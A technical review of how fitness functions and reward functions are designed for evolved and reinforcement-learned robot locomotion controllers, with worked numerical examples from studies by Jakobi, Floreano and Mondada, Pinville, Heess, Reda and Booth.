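Even a weight within that window would fill the early generations with robots that stand still. An early gait might cover a distance of 0.5 with a balance of 0.8, and standing still scores higher whenever the weight on balance is above 2.5. One remedy is to start with a small weight on balance and raise it once the robots can walk. Another is to keep the two scores separate with multi-objective selection.

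Multiplying the factors gives a motionless robot a score of zero, whatever its other factors are. The choice of units also doesn't affect the ranking, because measuring distance in centimetres instead of metres multiplies every score by 100. In a sum, the same change would make balance count a hundred times less relative to distance.

Products still contain weights, but they are less visible. The exponents act as weights. If balance enters as its square root, B beats A by only 4.7 to 4.5, and with an exponent of 0.4, A wins by 5.3 to 4.8. The scale that turns a measurement into a number between 0 and 1 also acts as a weight. If the designer defines balance as 1 − tilt/90°, a robot that leans 27° gets 0.7. If the designer sets the worst lean at 30° instead, the same robot gets 0.1, and its total score is one seventh as large.

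A product suits requirements that a gait must meet, such as keeping the body off the floor. A sum suits quantities that the designer is willing to trade at a known rate, such as metres against joules. A sum is risky for a requirement, because a long enough distance can always make up for breaking it.

### Gaits evolved without one of the terms

Few researchers have evolved gaits both with and without a term for energy or stability while changing nothing else. Jakobi came close to such a test by accident in *Running Across the Reality Gap*. He evolved controllers for an eight-legged robot about 30 cm long, using a deliberately crude simulator that was accurate only for a robot that stood up, kept its balance and did not pull its legs in different directions. At each time step, the score rewarded speed in whatever direction the situation called for, and subtracted a small penalty if the belly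 touched the ground and another if the robot was unstable. The program counted the robot as stable if its centre of gravity was inside the area between the feet of its four lowest legs.

During early runs, a bug effectively applied the instability penalty at random, but to Jakobi's surprise, evolution still produced controllers that worked satisfactorily on the real robot. The speed term probably made up for the faulty penalty. In this simulator, lower legs contributed more to the robot's speed, so the fastest robots kept the pushing legs down and lifted the legs that were swinging the other way. With eight legs, such a gait tends to be stable.

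This is weak evidence against assuming that a stability term is necessary. The belly penalty still worked in the faulty runs, and Jakobi gives no speeds or success rates to show whether those runs were slower or less reliable. Lacking a stability term would probably matter more for a two-legged robot.

Restrictions that protect a robot's motors can hinder the search for good gaits. In *Evolving gaits for physical robots with the HyperNEAT generative encoding*, Lee, Yosinski and colleagues used a rule on their four-legged robot, QuadraTot, that blocked combinations of joint positions that would put extreme torque on the legs. They left this rule out of the simulator, where motors can't burn out, because it hurt performance by limiting the kinds of gait evolution could explore in early generations. They kept the limits on each separate joint.

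Wolff, Pettersson and colleagues (2006) evolved walking for a simulated two-legged robot with 14 joint movements, using a supporting structure to steer evolution towards natural, human-like gaits. They then tested the best controller without the support. The support lets the robot step before its controller can keep it balanced. A fitness bonus for balance has the same purpose, but unlike the support, it also rewards standing still.

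Sony's group improved its robots' footwork by changing the test floor, without adding a term to the fitness function. Gaits evolved on smooth carpet often did badly on other surfaces and even on other robots of the same model, so the group laid six plastic rods across the carpet of the consumer robot's test area. A robot that took low steps caught a foot on a rod, fell and scored zero, and by the end of the runs the robots were lifting their feet over the rods. Hornby and colleagues ran evolution three times with the rods and three times without them, with 500 evaluations and about 25 hours per run. They then tested the best gait from each floor on four surfaces, using three robots. The gait that evolved among the rods was faster on all four. This is good evidence that the rods helped, though it compares only one gait from each floor. A score for foot height might have worked too, but the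 designer would have had to decide how high the robot should step.

### Hardware limits and the designer's picture of walking

The objection to all these terms follows from how Nelson and colleagues rank fitness functions. A term for a level body or an even stride rewards the robot for walking the way the designer imagines it should, even though other groups evolved working gaits by rewarding distance alone. Scoring a biped on how closely its joints follow a recorded human walk is close to using training data fitness.

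A static stability term like Jakobi's could have kept the Sony prototype from evolving its fastest gait, a pace that rocked from the two left legs to the two right legs. The pace covered 10.2 m per minute, compared with 6 m for the engineers' best hand-written gait. With only two feet on the floor, the supporting area shrinks to little more than a line, so the term would have penalised the pace through most of each stride. A pace that the engineers wrote by hand had at times moved the robot backwards, and a designer who went by that experience might well have ruled the gait out.

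But motors, gears and batteries have physical limits that do not depend on anyone's idea of how walking should look. A gait that strips a gear after ten minutes is a failure, even if it scores best in every seven-second trial. A short trial will not reveal that a gait draws more current than a motor can take unless the program measures the current.

Each side is right about some of the terms. Gomi and Ide's overcurrent term counts only commands that exceed what the motors can take. If the limit is 1 ampere, a gait that draws 0.9 scores the same on this term as one that draws 0.5, so evolution can use any current up to the limit. An energy term would score the 0.5-ampere gait higher. That is reasonable if the robot has to last all day on one battery, but otherwise it makes the robot slower for no benefit. Similarly, a robot needs a level body if it carries a camera or a tray of drinks, but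 otherwise a level body is a matter of taste. A designer who is unsure can evolve for distance first, measure the currents and tilt of the best gaits, and add terms only for the limits those gaits exceed.

Sony's consumer robot suggests that such terms are sometimes unnecessary. After the runs with the rods, the group started another run from one of its better gaits and evolved a trot that moved at 9 m per minute. Sony's quality assurance department approved the trot, and it became one of the gaits of the first commercial AIBO. The score had no term for energy, tilt or smoothness. But evolution was adjusting the settings of a program that already moved each foot along a smooth, repeating path, so much of the smoothness came from the controller's design.

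## Design knowledge outside the fitness function

Designers put much of what they know into the arena, the robot and the software, as Sony's engineers did with the program that moved their robot's feet. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used "tacit knowledge" for what people know but cannot fully put into words, such as how to keep a bicycle upright. Here the term is broader and covers any choice that affects the result but does not appear in the fitness function or, often, in the published paper. Designers could easily describe some of these choices but don't think to, and may not realise that others matter.

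| Where the knowledge sits | Example of a choice | What can depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | a lamp above the battery charger | how the robot finds its way back |
| Starting position | always facing the target | whether the robot has to search |
| Sensors | a battery gauge | whether the robot can time its return |
| Controller structure | the same small network for every leg | how regular the gait is |
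| Simulator | which legs count as carrying weight | which gaits score well |
| Noise | lights that change at random | whether the controller can rely on brightness |
| Number of test environments | one maze or 180 | whether the behaviour works anywhere else |

Mondada and Floreano warn that a weakness in any element of a robot strongly affects the robot's performance, because perception and action depend on each other. The same dependence makes it hard to tell which element made a robot succeed.

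### The robot that learned to recharge

Floreano and Mondada's recharging experiment, with the score V × (1 − i), shows how much the set-up can contribute. The 40 by 45 cm arena stood in a dark room. In one corner, a tower with 15 small lamps stood over a black patch of floor that represented the charger. A full simulated battery lasted 50 steps, and driving onto the patch refilled it at once. A trial ended when the battery ran out, or after 150 steps. The program then divided the robot's total points by 150, however long the trial had lasted.

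That last rule makes recharging worthwhile. Suppose that a robot earns 0.6 points for each step on open floor, and that a robot that recharges spends 10 of its 150 steps on the patch:

| Robot | Steps lived | Total points | Points ÷ 150 | Points ÷ steps lived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives around and never recharges | 50 | 30 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Sits on the charger | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drives around and recharges in time | 150 | 84 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

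If the program had divided by the number of steps lived, the robot that never recharges would have scored slightly higher than the one that does. The formula would have been the same, but selection would not have favoured returning to the charger. The battery also had to run down well within the 150 steps, or no robot would have needed to recharge.

The set-up also discouraged parking on the charger. The charger stood beside two walls, so a robot on it had very active proximity sensors, and the program gave no points for steps spent there. Floreano and Mondada suggest repeating the experiment without a fitness function, copying the robots that live longest. In this arena, that would probably have produced robots that sit on the charger, where they never run out of energy, so the fitness function was still needed to make them leave.

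The run used 100 controllers and 240 generations and took ten days. (Nelson and colleagues give ten hours, which would leave 1.5 seconds per trial.) The best robot at the end crossed the arena at nearly full speed, returned with about a tenth of its charge left, turned round on the charging patch and drove off. It avoided the charger when its battery was full and drove straight there when the battery was nearly empty. The activity of one neuron in its network varied with the robot's position and heading, so it worked as a rough map of the arena.

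Floreano writes in *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments* that neither the fitness function nor the controller contained explicit knowledge of the charger. This is true of the formula and of the network's connections, which started at random. But the network also had inputs for the battery level, for light, and from a sensor under the robot that could distinguish the black patch from the grey floor. The only light in the room stood over the charger. The designers had therefore given the robot ways to monitor its battery, locate the charger and recognise it, while evolution determined how the robot combined these inputs and when it turned back.

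To test how much the behaviour depended on the lamp, Floreano moved it to another corner and left the charger where it was. The robot drove to the lamp and searched around it until its energy ran out. He then continued evolution with the lamp in each of the three other corners. In the two slowest cases, the robots needed about 20 more generations to perform as well as the original, which had taken 240. They adapted faster when the lamp was diagonally opposite the charger, probably because the old map only needed reversing.

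The robots' success also depended on the empty floor. When Floreano and Mondada put small round obstacles in the arena from the start, the robots never learned to return regularly. When they added the obstacles only after the robots had learned to recharge, the run took almost 1,000 hours, and the best robots could reach the charger from only a few starting positions. The fitness function was the same in all these runs, so someone who tried it only in a cluttered arena could reasonably have concluded that it did not work.

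A robot's environment can shape its body as well as its behaviour. Joshua Auerbach and Josh Bongard evolved the bodies of simulated robots to travel over different terrain, and measured how complex the bodies became. When they also penalised complex bodies, the robots evolved more complex bodies in complex environments than in a simple one. A designer who chooses a flat floor for convenience may therefore get a simpler robot.

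### Simulating only what walking needs

A designer who builds a simulator has to decide which parts of the world to include. Jakobi turned this decision into a method, which he called minimal simulation. Jakobi, Husbands and Smith (1998), in *Robot Space Exploration by Trial and Error*, describe it in three steps:

1. Choose a small set of interactions between robot and world that are enough for the desired behaviour, and model them roughly.
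2. Vary everything else in the simulator at random from trial to trial, so that a controller that relies on it does badly.
3. Vary the chosen interactions slightly as well, so that controllers can cope with the difference between the rough model and the real robot.

The designer has to judge how much variation to use in the third step. Controllers exploit details of the model if there is too little, and nothing evolves if there is too much.

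The eight-legged robot had 16 motors, and a full simulation would have needed to model colliding legs, friction and the belly dragging on the floor. Jakobi left these out, arguing that none of them occurs when the robot walks properly. The simulator calculated only the speed of each side of the body. To do this, it multiplied the distance each leg moved by a number between 0 and 1, which was smaller the higher the leg was raised, and added the results for the four legs on that side.

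Suppose that two legs push the robot forward by 0.1 each while the other two swing the opposite way by 0.1. If the pushing legs are low, with a factor of 0.8, and the swinging legs are high, with a factor of 0.2, the side moves forward by:

2 × (0.1 × 0.8) − 2 × (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12

If all four legs are at the same height, the movements cancel and the side stays still. The model is physically wrong because a leg in the air cannot push or hold back a robot, but the gait it favours also works on the real robot.

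The simulation had no walls or obstacles either. The program simply set the sensor readings for four situations and held each for five simulated seconds. With L and R as the speeds of the left and right sides, the score at each step was:

| Sensor readings | Score per step | Behaviour it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing nearby | L + R | walking forward |
| Object on the right | R − L | turning left on the spot |
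| Object on the left | L − R | turning right on the spot |
| Bumper touched | −L − R | walking backward |

The program also subtracted small penalties for instability and for touching the floor with the belly. Nelson and colleagues omit these penalties from their version of the formula.

Random variation is central to the general method, but Jakobi needed very little of it here. He randomised the order of the four situations and did not reset the network between them, so a controller could not learn a fixed sequence. He added no noise to the walking model, because the real robot could walk a little faster or more jerkily than the simulated one and still do the task.

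Almost every run produced a good controller within about 3,500 generations, which Nelson and colleagues note is 10 to 100 times as many as most similar experiments needed. However, those generations took only about 14 hours to compute and simulated more than 11 weeks of walking. The recharging experiment took ten days to run 240 generations. On the real robot, the controllers walked forward, turned away from objects and backed off after a collision. Jakobi gives no measurements of this behaviour because the robot had no sensors to record its leg positions. He calls the claim that the controllers transferred a "bald statement of fact".

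### Did the robot learn to walk?

Nelson and colleagues regard Jakobi's method as roundabout programming of a known solution, so they do not accept that the robot learned anything new. This judgment is fair for obstacle avoidance, since the score specifies which way to turn. It is less fair for walking, because neither the score nor the simulator specified the order in which the legs should step. The controllers evolved a tripod gait, in which each leg moves exactly out of step with the one opposite.

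Even so, the designer's choices made a regular gait more likely. Jakobi used a network of six neurons for each leg, based on earlier work by Gallagher and Beer. All eight legs shared the same evolved numbers, so the 177-number genotype could not encode a different network for each leg. The connections between neighbouring legs and between opposite legs also followed a fixed pattern.

The structure of the controller can also affect how long evolution takes. Jakobi and colleagues used a minimal simulation of the Sussex camera robot, which had to drive to a white triangle and ignore a rectangle, to compare four kinds of network. The two conventional kinds needed 6,000 generations or more. Two new kinds, in which neurons could also influence each other through simulated gases that spread through the network, needed 1,000 to 3,000 and often fewer than 500. They call these results suggestive because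 they had only 5 to 15 runs of each kind and the evolutionary algorithm differed slightly between kinds. But if the comparison holds, the choice of network can change the length of a run more than tenfold on the same task. Someone comparing results from different laboratories could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the fitness function.

The same simulation used much heavier noise than the one for the walking robot. The lighting varied by up to 100%, and controllers that relied on a particular brightness failed. More than 50 successful controllers evolved, and all used one or both of two closely related strategies, whatever their network. In one, the robot moved until one of two carefully placed pixels was bright and the other was darker, which happened reliably only when it faced the triangle. In the other, it turned and compared the times at which two pixels, one above the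 other, lit up. The triangle is wider at the bottom, so it lit the lower pixel first, while the rectangle lit both at about the same time. The task, the shapes and the camera probably left few other ways to succeed.

### The reality gap as a design choice

In Jakobi's method, the gap between simulation and reality depends partly on what the designer chooses to model. He notes that designers can often give a controller enough information for a task in several ways, and that the choice affects which strategies can evolve. For example, if a simulated robot can detect a wall only by infrared, no controller will evolve to feel its way along the wall with the robot's whiskers, even if that would work better on the real machine.

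The method also requires the designer to know in advance what success looks like. Jakobi says that it may be of no use when the movements that produce success are not obvious beforehand, or are no easier to model than the rest. This is a serious limit for researchers who hope to evolve solutions they have not thought of. A detailed simulator allows more strategies, but it takes more work to build and more computation to run, and may still contain errors that evolution can exploit.

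In *Exploring New Horizons in Evolutionary Design of Robots*, Doncieux, Mouret and Bredeche (2009) call the reality gap clearly the most critical problem for practical applications. A year earlier, Nelson and colleagues had described it as largely answered, counting examples of controllers that had worked after transfer. Those examples show that transfer is possible, but Doncieux and colleagues were writing for roboticists who want to know whether the next controller will work. They also note that experiments on real robots mostly use populations of fewer than 30, and often fewer than 500 generations, because the trials take so long.

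One way to narrow the gap between simulation and reality for walking robots is to vary the simulated body during training. *Body Randomization Reduces the Sim-to-Real Gap for Compliant Quadruped Locomotion* reports this result. The designer then doesn't need to measure the body exactly, but still has to decide which properties to vary and how widely.

### A perfect score in one maze

*How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics* (Pinville, Koos and colleagues, 2011) compares how many environments 12 papers used to score a controller. Half used a single environment and none used more than ten. Four of the 12 did not test the finished controllers in any other conditions.

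To measure the effect, they evolved a simulated two-wheeled robot in a T-shaped maze. The robot received two letters in turn, either A or B and then X or Y, and had to turn left at the junction after A–X and right after any other pair. A correct turn earned 3 points for A–X and 1 point for each of the other three pairs, so a robot that always turned left or always turned right scored 3 out of 6.

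Pinville and colleagues varied the size of the maze and the robot's starting position and heading to make 180 environments. They compared five ways of scoring controllers, with 20 runs each and a budget of about 3.8 million trials per run:

| Environments that determine a controller's score | Median number solved, out of 180 | Runs that solved at least 150 |
|---|---|---|
| One, always the same | 3 | 0 of 20 |
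| Ten, the same throughout the run | 80 | 6 of 20 |
| Ten, drawn again at random every generation | 153 | 12 of 20 |
| All 180 | not given | 1 of 20 |
| One, plus an estimate for all 180 | 170 | 14 of 20 |

In the first row, the controllers quickly reached the maximum score in their one maze but typically failed in 177 of the 180. Their fitness scores could not reflect these failures because they were already at the maximum. Testing every controller in all 180 environments did not solve the problem either, because each generation then needed 36,000 trials and the budget ran out after about 110 generations.

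The last row is Pinville and colleagues' own method. Every controller runs in one maze, and in each generation the program tests just one controller in all 180. It then estimates how the others would do from how closely they behave like the controllers it has already tested. The estimate is an average in which each tested controller counts in proportion to 1/d², where d is the difference in behaviour. If one tested controller solved 170 mazes and differs by 1, and another solved 20 and differs by 2, the estimate is:

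(170 × 1 + 20 × ¼) ÷ (1 + ¼) = 140

The program uses this estimate as a second objective alongside the ordinary score, and a third objective rewards unusual behaviour. With 200 controllers per generation, it needs 380 trials, 180 of them for the one controller it tests fully.

The best controllers from this method also solved a median of 150 out of 180 mazes that the program had never used. These mazes were within the range of the old ones, though, so they were a fairly mild test.

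In a second, harder task, a robot had to collect four balls and put them in a basket. This time the new environments included a larger arena and more starting positions and headings. Controllers trained on randomly drawn environments collected a median of 2.13 balls in the familiar set but only 0.74 in the new one. With Pinville and colleagues' method, the median fell from 2.63 to 2.23. Random variation therefore helped mainly within the range the designers had chosen to vary. If the arena is always the same size during evolution, a controller can come to depend on that size no matter how often its starting position changes.

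Both tasks ran in a simple simulator without friction or slipping wheels, and nobody tested the controllers on a real robot. The winning method's developers also ran the comparison. But the failure in the first row does not depend on that method, and it is large enough to cast doubt on any result from a single environment.

### Is the fitness function the right thing to rank?

Nelson and colleagues rank only the fitness function because they consider the designer's knowledge most explicit there, and because many robots in the field have similar sensors and motors. They suggest that the other sources of designer knowledge may deserve a separate study.

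The point about similar robots holds for two Kheperas that avoid walls, but not for a Khepera in a recharging arena and an eight-legged robot in a minimal simulation. Nelson and colleagues consider more than the fitness function themselves, since their assessment of Jakobi's work relies partly on his "carefully structured" simulation.

Ranking fitness functions by the explicit knowledge they contain measures how visible the designer's knowledge is, not how much of it was used. Suppose one laboratory rewards a robot for returning to its charger when the battery is low, and another gives no such reward but ends the trial when the battery runs out. Both designers know that the robot should recharge. The ranking gives the second more credit for leaving the solution open, though that designer may only have moved the knowledge from the fitness function to the experimental set-up.

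A real robot runs out of energy, so a battery that runs down is a fact about the job rather than a hint about how to do it. One way to separate such facts from hints is to check whether a feature of the experiment will still be there when the robot is at work. Walls, gravity and a limited battery usually pass this test. A lamp over the charger passes only if the robot's future workplace has one, and starting each trial with the peg already in the gripper, as in Nakamura's first stage, fails. The test does not settle every case, since a sensor that stays on the robot permanently can still be a strong hint.

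Ranking the fitness functions was a reasonable practical choice for a survey of 53 works, because nearly every paper describes its fitness function in some form and there is no common scale for arenas or networks. Nelson and colleagues wanted the ranking to show how much the robot learned for itself, but it measures only how much the designer wrote into the formula.

### What another laboratory would need to know

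Some of the experiments above set good examples of reporting. Jakobi lists the ranges of all 177 evolved numbers, Floreano and Mondada put the numerical settings of their runs in an appendix, and Pinville and colleagues published their source code. On the other hand, Nelson and colleagues had to reconstruct several fitness functions from descriptions in words. To let another team repeat an experiment, a paper should include at least:

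- the complete score as the program calculates it, including penalties, what it divides by, when a trial ends and any steps that earn nothing;
- the size, materials and lighting of the arena, the range of starting positions, and what the robot does between trials;
- every sensor, with a note of which readings go to the controller and which only to the scoring program;
- the parts of the controller that evolution could not change, such as a fixed wiring pattern or a hand-written gait;
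- for a simulator, what it models, what it varies at random and over what range;
- the number of environments used for scoring, and results from a separate set that played no part in evolution;
- the number of runs, including those that failed, and any earlier versions of the score or arena that the group abandoned.

Laboratories have the least reason to publish the last item, but it is often the best guide to what mattered. Floreano and Mondada reported that obstacles stopped their robots from learning to recharge, so other groups know that the method depended on an empty floor.

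Even a full description may not show which choices were essential. Floreano's test with the lamp is a quick way to find out, because it needs only the finished controller and a change to one feature at a time. A laboratory could do the same with the arena's size, floor surface, starting positions and each sensor, and report how far performance falls. Repeating the whole evolutionary run without the feature is more informative, because evolution may find another solution, as it did when Floreano moved the lamp. On a real robot, each repeat can take another ten days, so most groups would have to limit such runs to the one or two features that affect performance most in the quick tests.

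## The same problems in reward design for deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning also trains neural networks to control robots, and the designer has to turn the desired behavior into a score. The reward function gives the learner a score at every time step, whereas evolution needs only one score for a whole trial.

### Step rewards and trial scores

A reinforcement learner tries to maximise the discounted sum of its rewards:

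J = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a common discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1%. The discount factor therefore affects which behaviour is best. If a robot can earn either 3 points after 50 steps or 10 points after 200, these are worth 1.8 and 1.3 with γ at 0.99, so the learner should take the smaller reward. With γ at 0.999 they are worth 2.9 and 8.2, so it should take the larger one. A fitness function usually has no such factor. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis use both kinds of score in one experiment, treating the discount factor as a setting of the learner and leaving it out of the fitness calculation.

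For walking, the two kinds of score can be almost the same. Forward speed, added up over every step without discounting, gives the distance from start to finish. Other fitness functions are harder to split into steps. Harvey's group scored each controller by the worst of its four trials, and Lan and colleagues divided net distance by the length of the path. A designer could give such a score as a single reward at the end of a trial, but the learner would get no reward before then.

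Sparse goals cause the bootstrap problem in both fields, but the methods use the first success differently. Evolution can only copy the whole controller that succeeded, including its useless behaviors. Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep Q-values, the estimates of each action's value that potential-based shaping acts on, so one success can raise the values of the actions that led to it.

Ending a trial at a fall has a stronger effect in reinforcement learning, because the robot loses all its future rewards. If the reward is positive at most steps, the robot earns more by staying up, even without a penalty for falling, but if it is negative at most steps, falling early is better. A robot that goes nowhere and loses 0.1 points per step for using its motors loses 6.3 discounted points in 100 steps, but only about 1 point if it falls after ten. Designers often prevent this with a survival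 bonus, a constant reward for each step without a fall.

### A forward reward on difficult ground

In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017), Heess, TB and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether varied terrain could replace detailed rewards. They simulated three bodies: a two-legged walker that could move only in a vertical plane, a four-legged robot and a humanoid with 21 motors. The terrain included hurdles, gaps, walls to steer around and platforms to jump onto or crouch under. The program generated a new course for every trial.

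The reward was mainly for forward speed. This table lists its terms and weights, and the class each term would probably fall into under the 2009 survey by Nelson and colleagues.

| Term | Walker | Four-legged robot | Humanoid | Survey class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 10 | 1 | 1, usually capped at 4 m/s | aggregate |
| Upright torso, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | none | behavioural |
| Distance of torso height from 1.2 m above the feet | −1 | none | none | behavioural |
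| Torso less than 0.3 m above the feet | −10 | none | none | behavioural |
| Sum of squared motor torques | −0.1 | −0.01 | −0.02 | behavioural |
| Squared speed over the ground | none | none | −0.005 | behavioural |
| Squared distance from the centre of the track | none | none | −0.05 | behavioural |
| Constant for every step | none | none | 0.02 | aggregate, if staying up is part of the task |

(The main text also mentions a penalty for the four-legged robot when it strays from the centre, but the printed formula has none.)

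Taken whole, all three functions would be tailored, the middle class in the survey. However, forward speed dominates. If torque is ignored, a walker that moves upright at 1 m/s receives a reward of 10.5 per step, and one that stands still receives 0.5. Posture matters mainly when the robot is nearly on the ground. A body lying flat with its torso 0.2 m above its feet would have to slide at 2.15 m/s to match the upright walker. Heess and colleagues adapted these terms from earlier work and did not tune them to produce particular movements.

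No term rewarded jumping, crouching or turning, yet the walker learned to jump hurdles nearly as tall as itself and to crouch under platforms. The four-legged robot learned to climb some obstacles and walk around others. A reward for speed doesn't encourage jumping on flat ground, but it does when a hurdle blocks the track, because a robot that cannot pass the hurdle stops collecting reward.

The terrain also had to contain easy obstacles. Heess and colleagues point out that the walker must sometimes clear an obstacle by chance before it can learn to do so reliably, which is the bootstrap problem. The walker improved faster on courses where the hurdles grew taller along the track than on courses that mixed high and low hurdles. This is a form of environmental staging that works automatically, since the walker reaches the tall hurdles only after it has passed the low ones.

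Training on hurdles also tended to make the walker and the four-legged robot cope better with changes in friction, slope and motor strength, though Heess and colleagues show this only for representative robots, not for a large sample. The humanoid was less predictable. Its gait varied widely between runs with identical settings, and its learning was sensitive to the reward, the network's starting weights and the rule for ending a trial.

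The experiment is good evidence that a designer can get complex movement without rewarding each part of it, but the designers still supplied knowledge in other ways. They chose obstacles that each body could overcome and gave the robot the height of the terrain ahead. The walker received these heights at a row of 50 points reaching 8 m in front of it. Processing the terrain in a separate part of the network sped up learning greatly.

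*Towards General and Autonomous Learning of Core Skills* (2020) supports the case for leaving the gait open. In it, seven simulated bodies learned to move with the same reward definitions. Two bipeds learned to skate when passive wheels were added to their feet, with no change to the rewards. A reward for a particular stepping pattern would probably have discouraged skating.

Real robots have made it harder to keep the reward simple. *Learning Agile Locomotion on Risky Terrains* (2023) reports that one reward function worked on all the simulated terrains, but the designers changed it slightly for each terrain to get elegant motion on the real machine. The function rewarded reaching a position and a heading, which would probably count as aggregate terms in the survey's classification. It also penalised collisions, fast joint movement and sudden acceleration of the body and feet, which are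 behavioural terms like those for smooth walking. On two terrains the designers added a reward for a standing pose, to prepare the robot for the next test.

### The price of staying upright

Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, varied the environment while keeping the learning algorithm fixed. They used standard simulated walkers and averaged ten runs for each condition. In one experiment, they gave a two-legged walker a survival bonus of 0, 1 or 5 points per step, then tested the trained walkers without counting the bonus. A bonus of 1 worked far better than the other two, because the walker tended to fall forward without a bonus and balanced without ever taking a step when the bonus was 5.

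An invented example shows why. The table gives the total discounted reward (γ = 0.99) for four behaviours that a learner might show while learning to walk.

| Behaviour | Forward reward per step | Steps before falling | Bonus 0 | Bonus 1 | Bonus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunges and falls | 3 | 20 | 55 | 73 | 146 |
| Stands still | 0 | never falls | 0 | 100 | 500 |
| Walks unsteadily | 2 | 100 | 127 | 190 | 444 |
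| Walks steadily | 2 | never falls | 200 | 300 | 700 |

Steady walking earns the most in every column, so here the bonus changes only the path that learning takes to reach it. Without a bonus, a robot that lunges would lose reward by learning to balance. With a bonus of 1, each behaviour earns more than the one before it. With a bonus of 5, a standing robot loses reward when it takes its first unsteady steps. A designer who adds a weighted balance term to a fitness function has the same problem, but can avoid it by multiplying balance by distance at the end of the trial. In reinforcement learning, the rewards from each step are normally added together.

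Time limits cause a problem in reinforcement learning that evolution does not have. The standard environments stop a trial after 1,000 steps even if the robot is walking well. A learner that treats this as a fall assigns no future reward to the robot's last posture. If the robot earns 1 point per step and its expected future reward is about 100 points, the learner would estimate 1 point for the final step, although the robot is in the same posture as before. Reda and colleagues corrected this by letting the learner count the reward it would have expected if the trial had continued. This improved results significantly, especially for the bodies that often reached the limit. Evolution uses only a controller's total score, so the time limit affects it through the length of the trial, as with Sims's falling towers.

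Starting positions mattered about as much as Pinville's mazes did. Reda and colleagues trained the walker from nearly identical postures, tested it from a wider range of joint angles, and compared it with walkers trained on the wider range.

| Joint angles at the start of the test, as a share of their full range | Trained on the same range | Trained on nearly identical postures |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,359 | 644 |
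| 50% | 1,793 | 199 |
| 100% | 585 | 10 |

The walker scored 2,459 on the narrow range of starts it was trained on, so a designer who tested it only there would not have noticed the weakness. Training on a wider range of starts somewhat reduced its reward and slowed its learning. The effect depended on the body, since a simulated cheetah trained on narrow starts did slightly better on the full range than one trained on the full range.

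Reda and colleagues also discuss earlier experiments by Farzad Abdolhosseini on motor strength. Simulated robots with stronger motors earned more reward, and those with motors below a certain strength did not learn to walk at all. But strong motors also tend to produce unnatural movement, so Reda and colleagues suggest starting with high limits and lowering them during training. Lee and colleagues had found something similar when evolution for QuadraTot did better in simulation without a rule against high torque.

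All these results come from fairly simple simulated bodies, and the new experiments used only one algorithm, so the best bonus for another robot may be quite different.

### Thirty experts and a small grid

Reinforcement-learning researchers also design their reward functions mostly by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. The paper quotes the field's standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, which tells designers to reward "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". This is close to the distinction between aggregate and behavioural terms in the survey of fitness functions. Booth and colleagues note that one of the textbook's examples breaks this rule by adding a bonus for exploration.

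They studied the practice with a task small enough to check exactly. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. The true score is the number of steps out of 200 on which the agent is not hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

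Thirty people with reinforcement-learning experience, mostly graduate students, each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. Of their final reward functions, 53% did not encode the task, because the best policy under those rewards scored worse on the true task for at least one placement of the food and water. With food and water at adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards were valid, but at opposite corners only 47% were.

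One participant's reward shows how the distance matters. It gave −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 when it was only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 when it was neither. The table compares one round trip to the food with staying at the water for the same time, assuming that the agent becomes thirsty ten steps after it drinks, which is the average.

| Distance from water to food | Steps in the trip | Reward for the trip | Reward for staying at the water |
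|---|---|---|---|
| 3 moves | 13 | 8.35 | 6.5 |
| 9 moves | 19 | 5.05 | 9.5 |

When the food is far away, the agent collects more reward by drinking forever. The participant had reasonably ranked being only hungry above being hungry and thirsty, but had not added up the reward the agent would collect by staying only hungry. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants rated how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate. The Khepera corridor formula also scores each moment and adds up the results, so evolutionary roboticists can make the same mistake.

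Booth and colleagues also tested whether a reward function that suits one learner suits another. They tried 5,196 reward functions on the grid with several settings of a simple algorithm and ranked them by the true score. The rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. One reward function did well at 0.8 and badly at 0.99.

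The participants' own choices showed the same problem. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier grids, 15 had discarded a reward that did clearly better with a standard version of at least one algorithm. One of them replaced four numbers between −0.1 and 1 with numbers 50 to 150 times as large, and the total true score with one standard algorithm fell from 138,092 to 1,031. Multiplying every score by 100 would not affect roulette-wheel selection, but it can disrupt a neural network's training.

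Evolution has a similar dependence. Floreano and Urzelai's light-switching score failed with one way of encoding the network but produced good robots with two others. So in both fields, a failed run is poor evidence that the score was wrong. The grid experiment covers only one simple task, though, and an hour is much less time than a laboratory spends on a real robot.

### Searching for the reward function

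If designers choose rewards badly, a program can search for them. Barto and colleagues formulated this search using a fitness function F, which gives one number to a learner's whole lifetime, and a reward function r, from which the learner learns step by step. The best reward function is the one whose learner achieves the highest average F over a range of environments, and it need not resemble F. In their experiment, an agent had to open boxes to get food, and F counted the meals it ate. They simulated lifetimes with 54,000 reward functions, some of which also gave rewards or penalties for the state of the boxes.

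Trying every combination becomes impossible when the reward can depend on many quantities. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) used genetic programming, which evolves small programs, to search for reward functions on the hungry and thirsty grid. With the evolved rewards, the agent ate more meals than with the best reward from an earlier exhaustive search, which could try only certain fixed values. Letting the programs also use the agent's position improved the result slightly. Adding up to four random, irrelevant inputs slowed evolution only a little.

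This arrangement runs a learning loop inside an evolutionary loop. Each candidate reward requires a complete training run, which took little computation on a grid but takes much more for a walking robot. The designer still has to define success in a fitness function, but that function can be sparse because the evolved reward can provide feedback on intermediate steps.

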